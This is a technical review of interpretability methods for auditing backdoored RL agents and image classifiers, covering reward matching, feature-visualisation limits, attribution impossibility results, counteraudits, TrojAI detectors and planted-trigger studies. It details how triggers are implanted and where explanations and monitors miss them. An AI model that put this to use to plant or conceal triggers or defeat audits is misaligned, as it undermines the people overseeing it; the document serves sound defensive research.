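VisionMask counts an explanation as good if the agent takes the same action when it sees only the highlighted pixels. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this action matching and argue that it is the wrong standard. A car that swerves left by 0.12 and one that swerves by 0.15 both avoid the oncoming traffic and earn the same reward. An explanation that must reproduce the exact angle may include details that do not matter to the task.

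Let s be a state, π the policy, R the reward, and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The two standards are

action matching: π(s ⊙ m) ≈ π(s)

reward matching: R(s, π(s ⊙ m)) ≈ R(s, π(s))

In reward matching, the agent chooses its action from the masked frame, but the environment computes the reward for that action in the real state. Environments do not normally supply a gradient for the reward, so Yang and colleagues trained the mask network by reinforcement learning, a method they call RL-in-RL. The network receives a penalty when the reward for the masked-frame action differs from the reward for the action chosen from the unmasked frame, and a further penalty keeps the mask small.

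They compared the standards in Duckietown, a driving simulator whose roads have a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. Action matching highlighted all three lines. Reward matching usually highlighted only the right-hand white line, which the agent was supposed to drive beside. They then removed one line at a time and measured the agent's performance, averaged over 100 random seeds. The agent did about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line, and much worse without the right line. Reward matching had therefore highlighted the line that most affected the agent's return.

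Yang and colleagues describe the attention to the yellow line as redundant, or even fake. As further evidence, they trained a new policy on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They conclude that the map must be wrong, since the policy had learned to drive without the line. But a policy can respond to something it never saw in training, which is what an auditor looking for hidden triggers worries about. Their measurements also suggest that the yellow line affected the original policy's exact actions but not its return, so the action-matched map may have correctly shown what influenced those actions.

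Reward matching could hide a trigger for the same reason. *BehaviorGuard* warns that a triggered agent may pursue another goal and still score well, in which case the mask can omit the trigger without changing the reward. A harmful action may also not reduce the reward until much later. In Pong, only 1.36% of time steps bring any reward or penalty. On the others, almost any action earns zero, so matching the reward of a single step barely constrains the mask. A version of RL-in-RL that sums rewards over several steps reduces this problem.

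Agents also played whole games while seeing only masked frames. In Seaquest, the average return was 2,561 with reward matching, 2,357 with action matching, 1,830 with blur-based maps and 836 with gradient maps. In Space Invaders, the two matching methods were practically tied, at 738 and 740. Playing a whole game is a tougher test than reproducing single actions because small errors can accumulate, but it still covers only the situations that come up in those games.

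### Perfect scores and missing states

All these scores are averages over states that someone sampled. Zuo and colleagues recorded an agent's play and kept a tenth of it for testing. Huber and colleagues used 1,000 states per game. Suppose that an explanation earns 1 point if it identifies the true cause of an action and 0 if it does not, and that an auditor tests it on 1,000 states:

no triggered state in the sample: 1,000 / 1,000 = 100%

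one triggered state, explained wrongly: 999 / 1,000 = 99.9%

If the trigger is missing from the sample, it cannot affect the score. Even if it appears in one of 1,000 sampled states, the method can fail on that state, the only one the auditor cares about, and lose just a tenth of a percentage point.

Trained explainers have an additional problem because they also learn from sampled states. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a driving agent failed at a zigzag turn it had never met in training, and the mask highlighted the grass beside the road. They interpret this as a shift in the agent's attention. But if the turn was also new to the mask network, the explanation itself could be wrong.

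### When is a visualisation unreliable?

Feature visualisation needs other tests, because it describes a unit's general behaviour instead of explaining one input. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisations without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal definition describes the reverse situation. Writing m(u) for the visualisation of unit u, a method is unreliable if there are two units u and v such that

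m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently

The formal version matters more for an audit, because under it a harmless unit and a dangerous one could have the same picture. Under the verbal version, if a unit acquires a response to a trigger that never appears in the test data, a method whose picture changed to show the trigger would count as unreliable, because the unit's behaviour on those data stays the same. Whether the definition suits an audit therefore depends on which data count as relevant.

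Geirhos and colleagues also show that a network's builder can make its visualisations misleading while barely affecting its normal performance. Reassuring visualisations are therefore weak evidence about a network from an untrusted supplier.

They then tested Inception-V1, a photograph classifier that nobody had manipulated. Each unit in its last layer stands for one class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. If an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this with a rank correlation between activations, scaled so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is the similarity of two from different classes.

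Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualisations and real images of the same class was close to 0. A visualisation of a cat activated these layers about as differently from a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns, but the scores stayed low in layers that supposedly recognise parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They add that passing the check would not prove a method trustworthy.

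The check compares visualisations with natural images, which suits explanations of normal behaviour. A visualisation of a hidden trigger should resemble triggered inputs instead, and an auditor who has none cannot make that comparison. Low similarity to natural images could mean that the visualisation is an artefact or that it shows something the natural images lack.

### What the strongest response can prove

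Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation guarantees a correct prediction about a unit. They made the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the optimisation works perfectly. The user receives the two inputs that give the unit's highest and lowest outputs, along with those output values, and has to predict the output for a new input.

Two very simple units show why this is hard. Let a and b be inputs between 0 and 1, and let

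f = 0.9a + 0.1b and g = 0.1a + 0.9b

The functions f and g both have their highest output, 1, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

Always guessing the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest outputs gives an error of at most half the range. Under the theorem, no way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. For any unit, there is another with the same visualisation on which the prediction is off by at least half the range. There is also no guarantee that the user can tell whether a new input will bring the unit closer to its highest or its lowest output.

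The same holds if the user knows that the function is piecewise linear, or that it never decreases as the inputs grow. A full guarantee is possible only in very restricted cases, such as a constant function or a linear function of one variable. If the user knows that the output can change only slowly, they can at least tell which extreme is closer.

These worst-case results concern predicting a unit's response to every input, and an auditor may need much less. If the trigger produces the unit's strongest response, a perfect visualisation will display it, and running the policy on that input can confirm the finding. The theorem does not rule this out, but it means that a harmless-looking picture does not guarantee safety, because the unit might respond to a trigger almost as strongly as to the input in the picture.

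### An impossibility theorem for attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a comparable result for attribution methods that are linear as well as complete. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

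The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when feature j moves up or down by at most δ from its present value. One might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer under each hypothesis, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. The theorem states that any decision based only on the attribution satisfies

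specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves a half for both, which is already on this limit.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range in question, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition.

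A model with one input shows how the proof works. Take the baseline 0 and the input 1, and compare

f(x) = |x − 0.5| and g(x) = −|x − 0.5|

Both functions have the same value at 0 as at 1, so completeness forces a score of zero for each. But both depend on x, and near x = 1 one is rising while the other is falling. The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away to give the score any desired value.

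In the toy policy, the corner pixel's score of zero was correct on the clean input. The theorem shows that a complete and linear method can also give zero to a feature that does matter on the input being explained.

Attribution methods might work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests were severe because they treated single pixels as features. One pixel seldom matters much, and people normally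 read saliency maps by region.

The theorem does not cover gradients or blur-based maps. Gradients are in fact reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, although a trigger is usually a large change. Running the model many times also works. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the probability of noticing a change of at least ε in n random trials is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

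With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough to find the effect of one feature with 92% probability. For ten features that have to change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach is practical only when the auditor already suspects a particular small part of the input, not for a blind search over a whole screen.

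### Scoring explanations by repairs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the user's task first and then judging methods by how well they serve it. Rachum and colleagues propose doing this for agents by scoring methods by repairs. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, is a design from August 2026 and has no results yet.

A language-model coding agent receives the policy, its source code and weights, and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It then submits a repaired policy. If P is average performance, the repair score is

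(P after repair − P broken) / (P intact − P broken)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Each combination of fault and method gets at least six runs.

Two controls make the scores interpretable. In the no-method baseline, the coding agent must find the fault without an explanation method. Subtracting this baseline's score from a method's score shows what the method contributed. In the "cheat oracle" control, the agent receives a plain description of the fault, so its score indicates how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself. Rachum and colleagues treat this score as a soft upper limit, because a good explanation might be more useful for the repair than the description.

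They expect at least one method to do worse than using no method on some fault, because it draws attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They also note that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person, that the result depends on how well the method is documented, and that the language model may already know the standard bugs from its training.

The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and an agent that gives too little weight to future reward. These faults affect ordinary performance, so repairing them should noticeably raise the score. A hidden trigger would not fit the formula as easily. Suppose a policy normally earns 100 points per episode, but a trigger reduces its score to zero in one episode out of 10,000. The faulty policy then averages 99.99 points instead of 100, and random variation between runs would hide the improvement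 from a perfect repair. To include such faults, the benchmark would have to score repaired policies on episodes that contain the trigger.

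## Comparing explanations of tampered and normal image classifiers

Denain and Steinhardt wanted to test interpretability methods on more realistic changes than randomised weights, so they trained image classifiers with known faults and checked whether the explanations differed from those of normal classifiers. They call this a "counteraudit" because it uses deliberately faulty models to test an auditing method. The experiment is from 2022 and didn't involve policies, but it tested attribution and feature visualisation on the same backdoored networks, with and without the trigger in the input.

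### Twenty-four altered networks

All the networks were versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, and nearly all were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve normal networks differed only in their random seed. Another 24 networks each had one of seven anomalies.

| Anomaly | Networks | Change to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 3 | Random noise on every image |
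| Adversarial training | 6 | Small changes to the images, chosen to cause mistakes |
| Shape bias | 1 | Stylised images, in which texture is a poor guide to the class |
| Spurious feature | 4 | The number of the correct class printed on 10% to 100% of images |
| Backdoor | 6 | A trigger on some images, which also get the attacker's label |
| Missing class | 3 | No images of one class |
| Blurred faces | 1 | Blurring over people's faces |

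Denain and Steinhardt call the first three anomalies stark because they usually reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. The shape-biased network, for example, was right only 60.2% of the time. An auditor could find most of these anomalies with an accuracy test. The other four are subtle. The backdoored networks lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when the trigger was present.

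The experiment covered four attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps of the previous two. Each explained the score of whichever class the network predicted. The fifth method was caricatures. If h(x) is the list of a layer's activations on a photograph x, the caricature of x is the image x′ that solves

maximise h(x′) · h(x) over all images x′

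The dot product is large when x′ strongly activates the same units as the photograph x, so the optimised image exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in x. Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures for seven layers, running 512 optimisation steps for each caricature with the usual constraints against noise. The calculation does not use the predicted class.

### The anomaly score

Two normal networks never produce identical explanations, so a difference between a suspect network and one normal network proves little. The anomaly score therefore compares the suspect with the normal networks relative to how much they differ among themselves. Let z be the suspect's visualisation of an image, let z₁, …, z₁₂ be those of the normal networks, and let d be a distance between two pictures:

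A = [average of d(z, zᵢ) over the normal networks] / [average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over pairs of normal networks]

If the normal networks' pictures are 0.2 apart on average and the suspect's picture is on average 0.3 away from them, A is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. For the distance d, Denain and Steinhardt used LPIPS, which compares how another trained network responds to the two pictures and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

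They averaged the score over 50 photographs from the ImageNet test set and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's. The photographs contained no triggers, so this test corresponds to auditing a policy in a clean environment. The table gives the number of networks detected.

| Method | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Spurious feature (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
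|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every method detected all the stark anomalies except the mildest form of adversarial training, which at least one method missed. Guided backpropagation did much better than integrated gradients on backdoors, which is odd because guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when all the weights are random.

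Six backdoored networks is a small sample, so some of these results could be luck. If a method's scores followed the same distribution for backdoored and normal networks, the highest of the 18 scores would belong to a backdoored network a third of the time, and the method would detect at least one. The single detection by integrated gradients is therefore no evidence that the method responds to backdoors. Under the same assumption, all six backdoored networks would outscore all 12 normal ones only once in 18,564 times, so the result for caricatures is very unlikely to be luck.

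The caricature result is less robust than it looks. The score is an average over seven layers, and single layers detected between zero and five of the six backdoors. Results also varied with the distance used. When Denain and Steinhardt computed LPIPS with two other networks, caricatures detected five and six backdoors, while guided backpropagation detected one and five. An auditor with one suspect network could not tell which version to trust.

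Caricatures were also poor at detecting spurious features, whereas integrated gradients found all four affected networks. This may be because a network trained to read a number in the corner of the image stays sensitive to that corner even when it is empty, and a gradient would show that sensitivity. If so, the best method depends on the fault, which the auditor doesn't know.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy. Their normal networks differed only in the random seed, and for half of the backdoored networks the trigger appeared on 30% to 50% of the training images, far more than a careful attacker would use. They therefore regard failure as strong evidence against a method, but success as only weak evidence for it. By that standard, the worst result was that the methods could not distinguish a network trained without backpack images from one trained with them, probably because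 the missing class shares most of its features with other classes. It might be just as hard to detect that a driving agent was trained without examples of careless pedestrians.

### Flagging triggered images

The second test was whether a method could identify the images that a faulty network handles abnormally. For each network with a subtle anomaly, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 normal images and 40 abnormal ones, such as photographs with the trigger added, and computed an anomaly score for each image.

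They summarised the results with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three triggered images score 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9, and three normal images score 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The triggered image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 78%. Guessing gives 50%, and with 40 images of each kind, a result between 40% and 60% could be due to chance.

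All four attribution methods scored at least 94% on the six backdoored networks. Guided backpropagation scored 100% on every network, and integrated gradients had the lowest single score. Caricatures of the three earliest layers scored between 37% and 60%, mostly chance level. Only caricatures of the last of the seven layers did reasonably well, scoring 69% to 93%.

This reverses the order of the detection test, in which caricatures were best and integrated gradients worst. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that attribution does better here because it highlights particular regions, and a trigger occupies one. But they point out that highlighting regions should also have helped with the printed class numbers, where attribution scored only 42% to 85%.

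The choice of output probably contributed, because each attribution explains the class that the network predicts. On a triggered photograph, the backdoored network predicts the attacker's label while normal networks should mostly predict the true one, so their maps explain different classes. The maps would probably differ even if none of them highlighted the trigger. On an ordinary photograph, the networks mostly agree on the class and there is no trigger to highlight.

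Caricatures have the opposite problem, because their anomaly score is already high on normal images and a small trigger may not raise it much further. Training with a backdoor evidently changed how the layers respond to photographs in general, which is why caricatures could detect it without a trigger. A trigger should make more difference near the output, where the network's representation must start to reflect the attacker's label. This would explain why the last layer did best, although Denain and Steinhardt did not test the idea.

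The near-perfect flagging scores would be of little use in an audit, because getting them takes both triggered images and normal networks. An auditor who had both could simply compare the networks' predicted labels. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used more sophisticated backdoors and tested whether the maps mark the trigger itself. Most of the seven attribution methods failed.

For other anomalies, even supplying the abnormal images often did not help. For missing classes, only 2 of 33 results were above 70%. Across all the subtle anomalies, 54% of the results were between 40% and 60%.

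### Signals the user does not know about

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the same difficulty from the user's side. A spurious signal predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Several earlier studies had used explanations to find such signals, but the researchers had usually suspected the signal beforehand.

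The experiment was semi-synthetic, with real images and artificial signals. The images were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues added a signal to the training images of one class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then added the signal to images that the trained model had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction switched to the class with the signal. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. A spurious model behaves much like a backdoored one, since adding a tag can make it classify a teenager's hand as a child's.

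They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution, with plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
- Concept activation, with a method called TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, a linear classifier finds the direction in a layer that separates them from other images, and the method measures how movement along that direction would change a class score.
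- Training-point ranking, which estimates how much each training image influenced the model's result on a given test image.

The team compared attribution maps using SSIM, a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives average SSIM values for the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, integrated gradients | Blur, gradient | Blur, integrated gradients |
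|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Spurious and normal model, both on images without the signal | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Spurious and normal model, both on images with the signal | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The first row describes a user who already suspects the signal and has images that contain it. The maps then reveal the tag fairly well, but not the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. The second row describes an auditor with clean data. If the spurious model's maps look like the normal model's, nothing will alert the auditor.

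Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution does not reveal an unknown signal, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the maps of spurious and normal models did differ. But none of their measures compares two normal models, so we can't tell whether the difference is unusual. Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score includes this comparison in its denominator.

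The evidence on false alarms is stronger. On tagged images, normal models' maps also tended to highlight the tag, although it hardly ever changed their predictions. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. An auditor who rejected every model whose map highlighted the tag would therefore also reject normal models.

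TCAV had fewer false alarms, but it can only test concepts that the user proposes. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected the first two but not the blur. Its scores for other concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, did not indicate a problem. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and did not help with stripes or blur. Similarly, training-point ranking helps only if the user chooses a test image with a tag and notices that the most influential training images also have tags.

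In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some were told about possible spurious signals. Those who were not told gave spurious models a median rating of 4 when they saw only the predictions and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations therefore made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Training-point rankings also lowered the rating of normal models to 3. Among participants who knew about the signals, only those using TCAV rated the spurious models below 3.

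### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. They demonstrated the problem with artificial heat maps, including an ideal set that always marked the signal when it should and a set of pure noise. The measure barely distinguished the two sets on images without the signal, where the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal models was 0.991 for the ideal set and 0.996 for the noise.

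They instead trained a second network to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious model. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. The second network learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is this network's accuracy, so a score of 50% means the explanations gave it no usable information.

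The name comes from information theory. For an ideal reader,

loss ≈ 1 − D

where the loss is measured in bits and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their trained readers were not good enough for the approximation to hold.

They used two collections of simple synthetic shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three signals: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The explanations were integrated gradients, the most influential training examples, and concepts extracted from the network's activations. The hardest images, and the most relevant to an audit, contained no signal and belonged to classes unconnected to it. The table gives the percentage accuracy on these images.

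| Data and signal | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 59.0 | 86.0 | 57.8 |
| dSprites, stripe | 68.9 | 82.9 | 59.6 |
| dSprites, noise | 61.0 | 70.7 | 65.2 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.7 | 84.4 | 63.6 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.4 | 64.5 | 56.6 |

Every figure is above 50%, and integrated gradients were almost perfect on 3dshapes, although a person would see no obvious sign of the signal in those heat maps. A hidden dependence can therefore leave a trace in explanations of unrelated clean images. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for ways to extract this information.

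This contradicts the user study less than the two titles suggest. The reader learned from 70 models that all relied on the same signal as the models in the test. It was not given a description of the signal, but someone had to know the signal to create those 70 models. The published scores do not show whether a reader trained on stripes would recognise a model that relies on a square. Without that evidence, the method has only been shown to detect another instance of a known fault, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

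### Other outputs and other comparisons

Denain and Steinhardt's attributions, like most heat maps used in practice, explain the class that the network predicted. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) had already proposed explaining the classes it did not predict. The method relies on a backdoored network storing a robust trigger in a few units of its second-to-last layer. On a clean image, those units contribute little to the predicted class but receive high attribution when the method explains the attacker's target class. The method therefore explains every class in turn, activates the units with high attribution, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. This would take little compute for a policy with nine actions, though a policy may not store its trigger in so few units.

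More recent methods compare networks through their internal representations instead of through separate pictures. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) used non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique used on CoinRun, to explain each of two versions of a small digit classifier, one 94% accurate and the other 98%. The explanations were indistinguishable. The two versions differed in their weak responses to ambiguous digits, but the galleries showed only the examples with the strongest responses.

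Kondapaneni and colleagues' own method ranks the other images for each image by how near they are in each network's representation. It then shows groups of images that one network places close together and the other does not. When they removed the concept "spotted wing" from a bird classifier's representation, the method showed groups that mixed birds with spotted and unspotted wings. The method needs one reference model instead of a dozen. However, it can only group the images it is given, and they did not test it on backdoors.

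A suspect network might also have unusual attributions merely because it is a different type of model from the references. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but have different feature attributions. When the attributions of four such models disagreed strongly on a case, a fifth model's attributions agreed with them only 34.1% of the time, compared with 89.2% when the four mostly agreed.

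Recent work on backdoored image classifiers still depends on special knowledge or data. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found a direction in a network's activations that represents the trigger, and could strengthen or weaken the backdoor by changing it. They had to know the trigger to find the direction, but they also propose a way to detect some inconspicuous triggers from the weights alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a method for flagging inputs on seven kinds of backdoor. The method requires trusted images that the network has not seen in training.

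The counteraudit has become a common way to evaluate interpretability tools, now mainly on language models. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, provides 56 models with hidden behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results vary with how the developers implanted the behaviour, and that success on implanted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arose naturally. This caution also applies to Denain and Steinhardt's six backdoors, which all came from one training recipe.

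### Reference models for policies

Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that auditors often lack a set of normal models. To get them for a policy, the auditor would have to train a dozen agents in the same environment, with the same reward and a similar network. That requires the training environment and a lot of computing power, and an auditor who had both could use one of the new agents instead of the suspect one.

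Saliency maps would also be harder to compare for agents than for image classifiers. Normal agents may learn different strategies that earn the same reward, such as digging a tunnel on the left or the right in Breakout. Their saliency maps would then differ for harmless reasons, which would increase the denominator of the anomaly score and make a tampered agent harder to detect. The auditor must also show every agent the same states, but a state that is very common for one agent may be rare for another.

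Even so, there is direct evidence that attribution on clean states can detect tampered agents. It comes from TrojAI, a programme on hidden triggers run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

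The agents had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava. In the first environment, the trigger was a change in the scale and offset of everything the agent observed, and it made the agent walk into the lava. In the second, the lava was in random places and the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a type of in-distribution trigger that Ashcraft and Karra introduced.

The detector runs the suspect agent on clean states, so it does not need the trigger. It computes the derivative of each action's score, and of the value, with respect to each input. These derivatives are signed gradient saliency. A classifier takes the derivatives for many states together, along with measures of the agent's uncertainty over actions, and predicts whether the agent has a backdoor. It learns from agents known to be tampered or normal, much as Cardozo and colleagues' second network learned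 from known models.

The AUROC was 99% in the first environment and 98% in the second without further tuning, so the detector had not merely memorised one environment or trigger. In a published example, the normal agent had negative attributions that discouraged it from entering the lava, and the tampered agent had none.

This result is much better than the toy policy with three inputs would suggest, because that policy's clean gradient contained no trace of the trigger. The difference may arise because the attacker rewarded these agents for entering lava when the trigger was present. Lava also appears in ordinary play, so this training could easily affect how the agents treat it in clean states. A trigger whose response involved nothing from the normal game might leave a fainter trace. The harmful response was also the same in both environments, so the detector's transfer between them does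 not show that it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of attack.

Unlike Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score, the detector needs examples of tampered agents as well as normal ones. It detects tampering but does not recover the trigger or flag the states that contain it.

The number of reference models an auditor needs depends partly on how the attacker made the tampered one. In later rounds, TrojAI reduced the number of example models, sometimes to one normal and one tampered. Reese and colleagues write that detection became significantly easier when all the suspect models were fine-tuned from the same source model, because a detector could examine how each had changed from the original. They were comparing weights, but having the original should also help when comparing explanations. If an attacker has modified a public policy, the original may be a better reference than a dozen newly trained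 policies, though a policy trained from scratch has no original to compare with.

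## Asking people to find planted triggers in an image classifier

An auditor who knows that a classifier contains a backdoor still has to find out what triggers it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested how well interpretability methods help with this. They planted recognisable triggers, such as a smiley face or a fork, in an image classifier. They ran attribution methods on images that contained a trigger to see whether the methods highlighted it. They also used feature visualisation and related methods to generate pictures of the triggers from what the network had learned, without using any images that contained them. A thousand people then tried to recognise the triggers in the generated pictures.

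### Twelve recognisable triggers

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that could already classify ImageNet photographs and trained it for two more passes through the training images, some of which they had altered or relabelled. The success rate in the table is the percentage of held-out images with the trigger to which the network gave the attacker's label.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Attacker's label | Success rate |
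|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
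| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The patches were 64 pixels wide on 224 × 224 images, so each covered about 8% of the picture. Their position varied, and their edges were blurred to keep the network from reacting only to a sharp border. A style trigger repaints the whole photograph in the texture of another picture, so there is no particular region to find. Patches and styles appeared in about 1 in 3,000 training images. For the natural objects, the team changed only the labels. For example, a detector picked out images that already contained a fork, and the team relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images as cicadas. This training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage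 points.

The team argues that methods which depend on a dataset cannot find a trigger unless the dataset contains it. Such methods would therefore miss the patches and styles, but some ordinary photographs contain forks. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the relabelling rate suggests, about 33 contain one, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". An auditor who looked through everything the network labelled "cicada" might well notice the forks without any interpretability method.

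### Sixteen attribution methods and an edge detector

The attribution test used only the patches, because they have a clear outline. Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods on 100 images with a patch, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, an older design. Ten of the methods rely on gradients and six alter the input. The team scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its heat map and a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness.

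Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, which does not use the network. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, including plain gradients and LIME, which hides random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. The remaining ten did not beat the edge detector, even though every image they received contained the trigger.

This is a poor result, but the score is also strict. Suppose a heat map marks a fraction a of the image, all of it inside a patch that covers a fraction b. The correlation is then

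r = √( a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) )

If the map highlights exactly a tenth of the patch's pixels and nothing else, a is 0.008, b is 0.08 and r is only 0.30, even though anyone who looked at the map would find the patch at once. A low correlation can therefore mean that a map highlights the wrong place or too little of the right place.

### A box around the trigger

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) had asked the same question in *What Do You See?*, with different triggers and a different score. They built 36 backdoored classifiers of three designs. Half had one trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight small triggers that differed in colour, texture or shape, and each trigger led to a different label. Some triggers were always in the bottom right corner, and others appeared at random positions.

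Lin and colleagues turned the heat maps of seven attribution methods into boxes by running an edge detector on each map and drawing the smallest rectangle around everything it found. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the box and the true trigger by the total area the two cover. They also pasted the original pixels back inside the box and measured how often the network returned to the correct label. They call this the recovering rate, but this report uses "restoration rate" because "recovery" can also mean naming the trigger. The table gives results for one network design, VGG-16, with a grey square at a random position as the trigger.

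| Method | Overlap, 20 pixels | Overlap, 60 pixels | Restored, 20 pixels | Restored, 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.47 | 92% | 84% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.23 | 51% | 22% |
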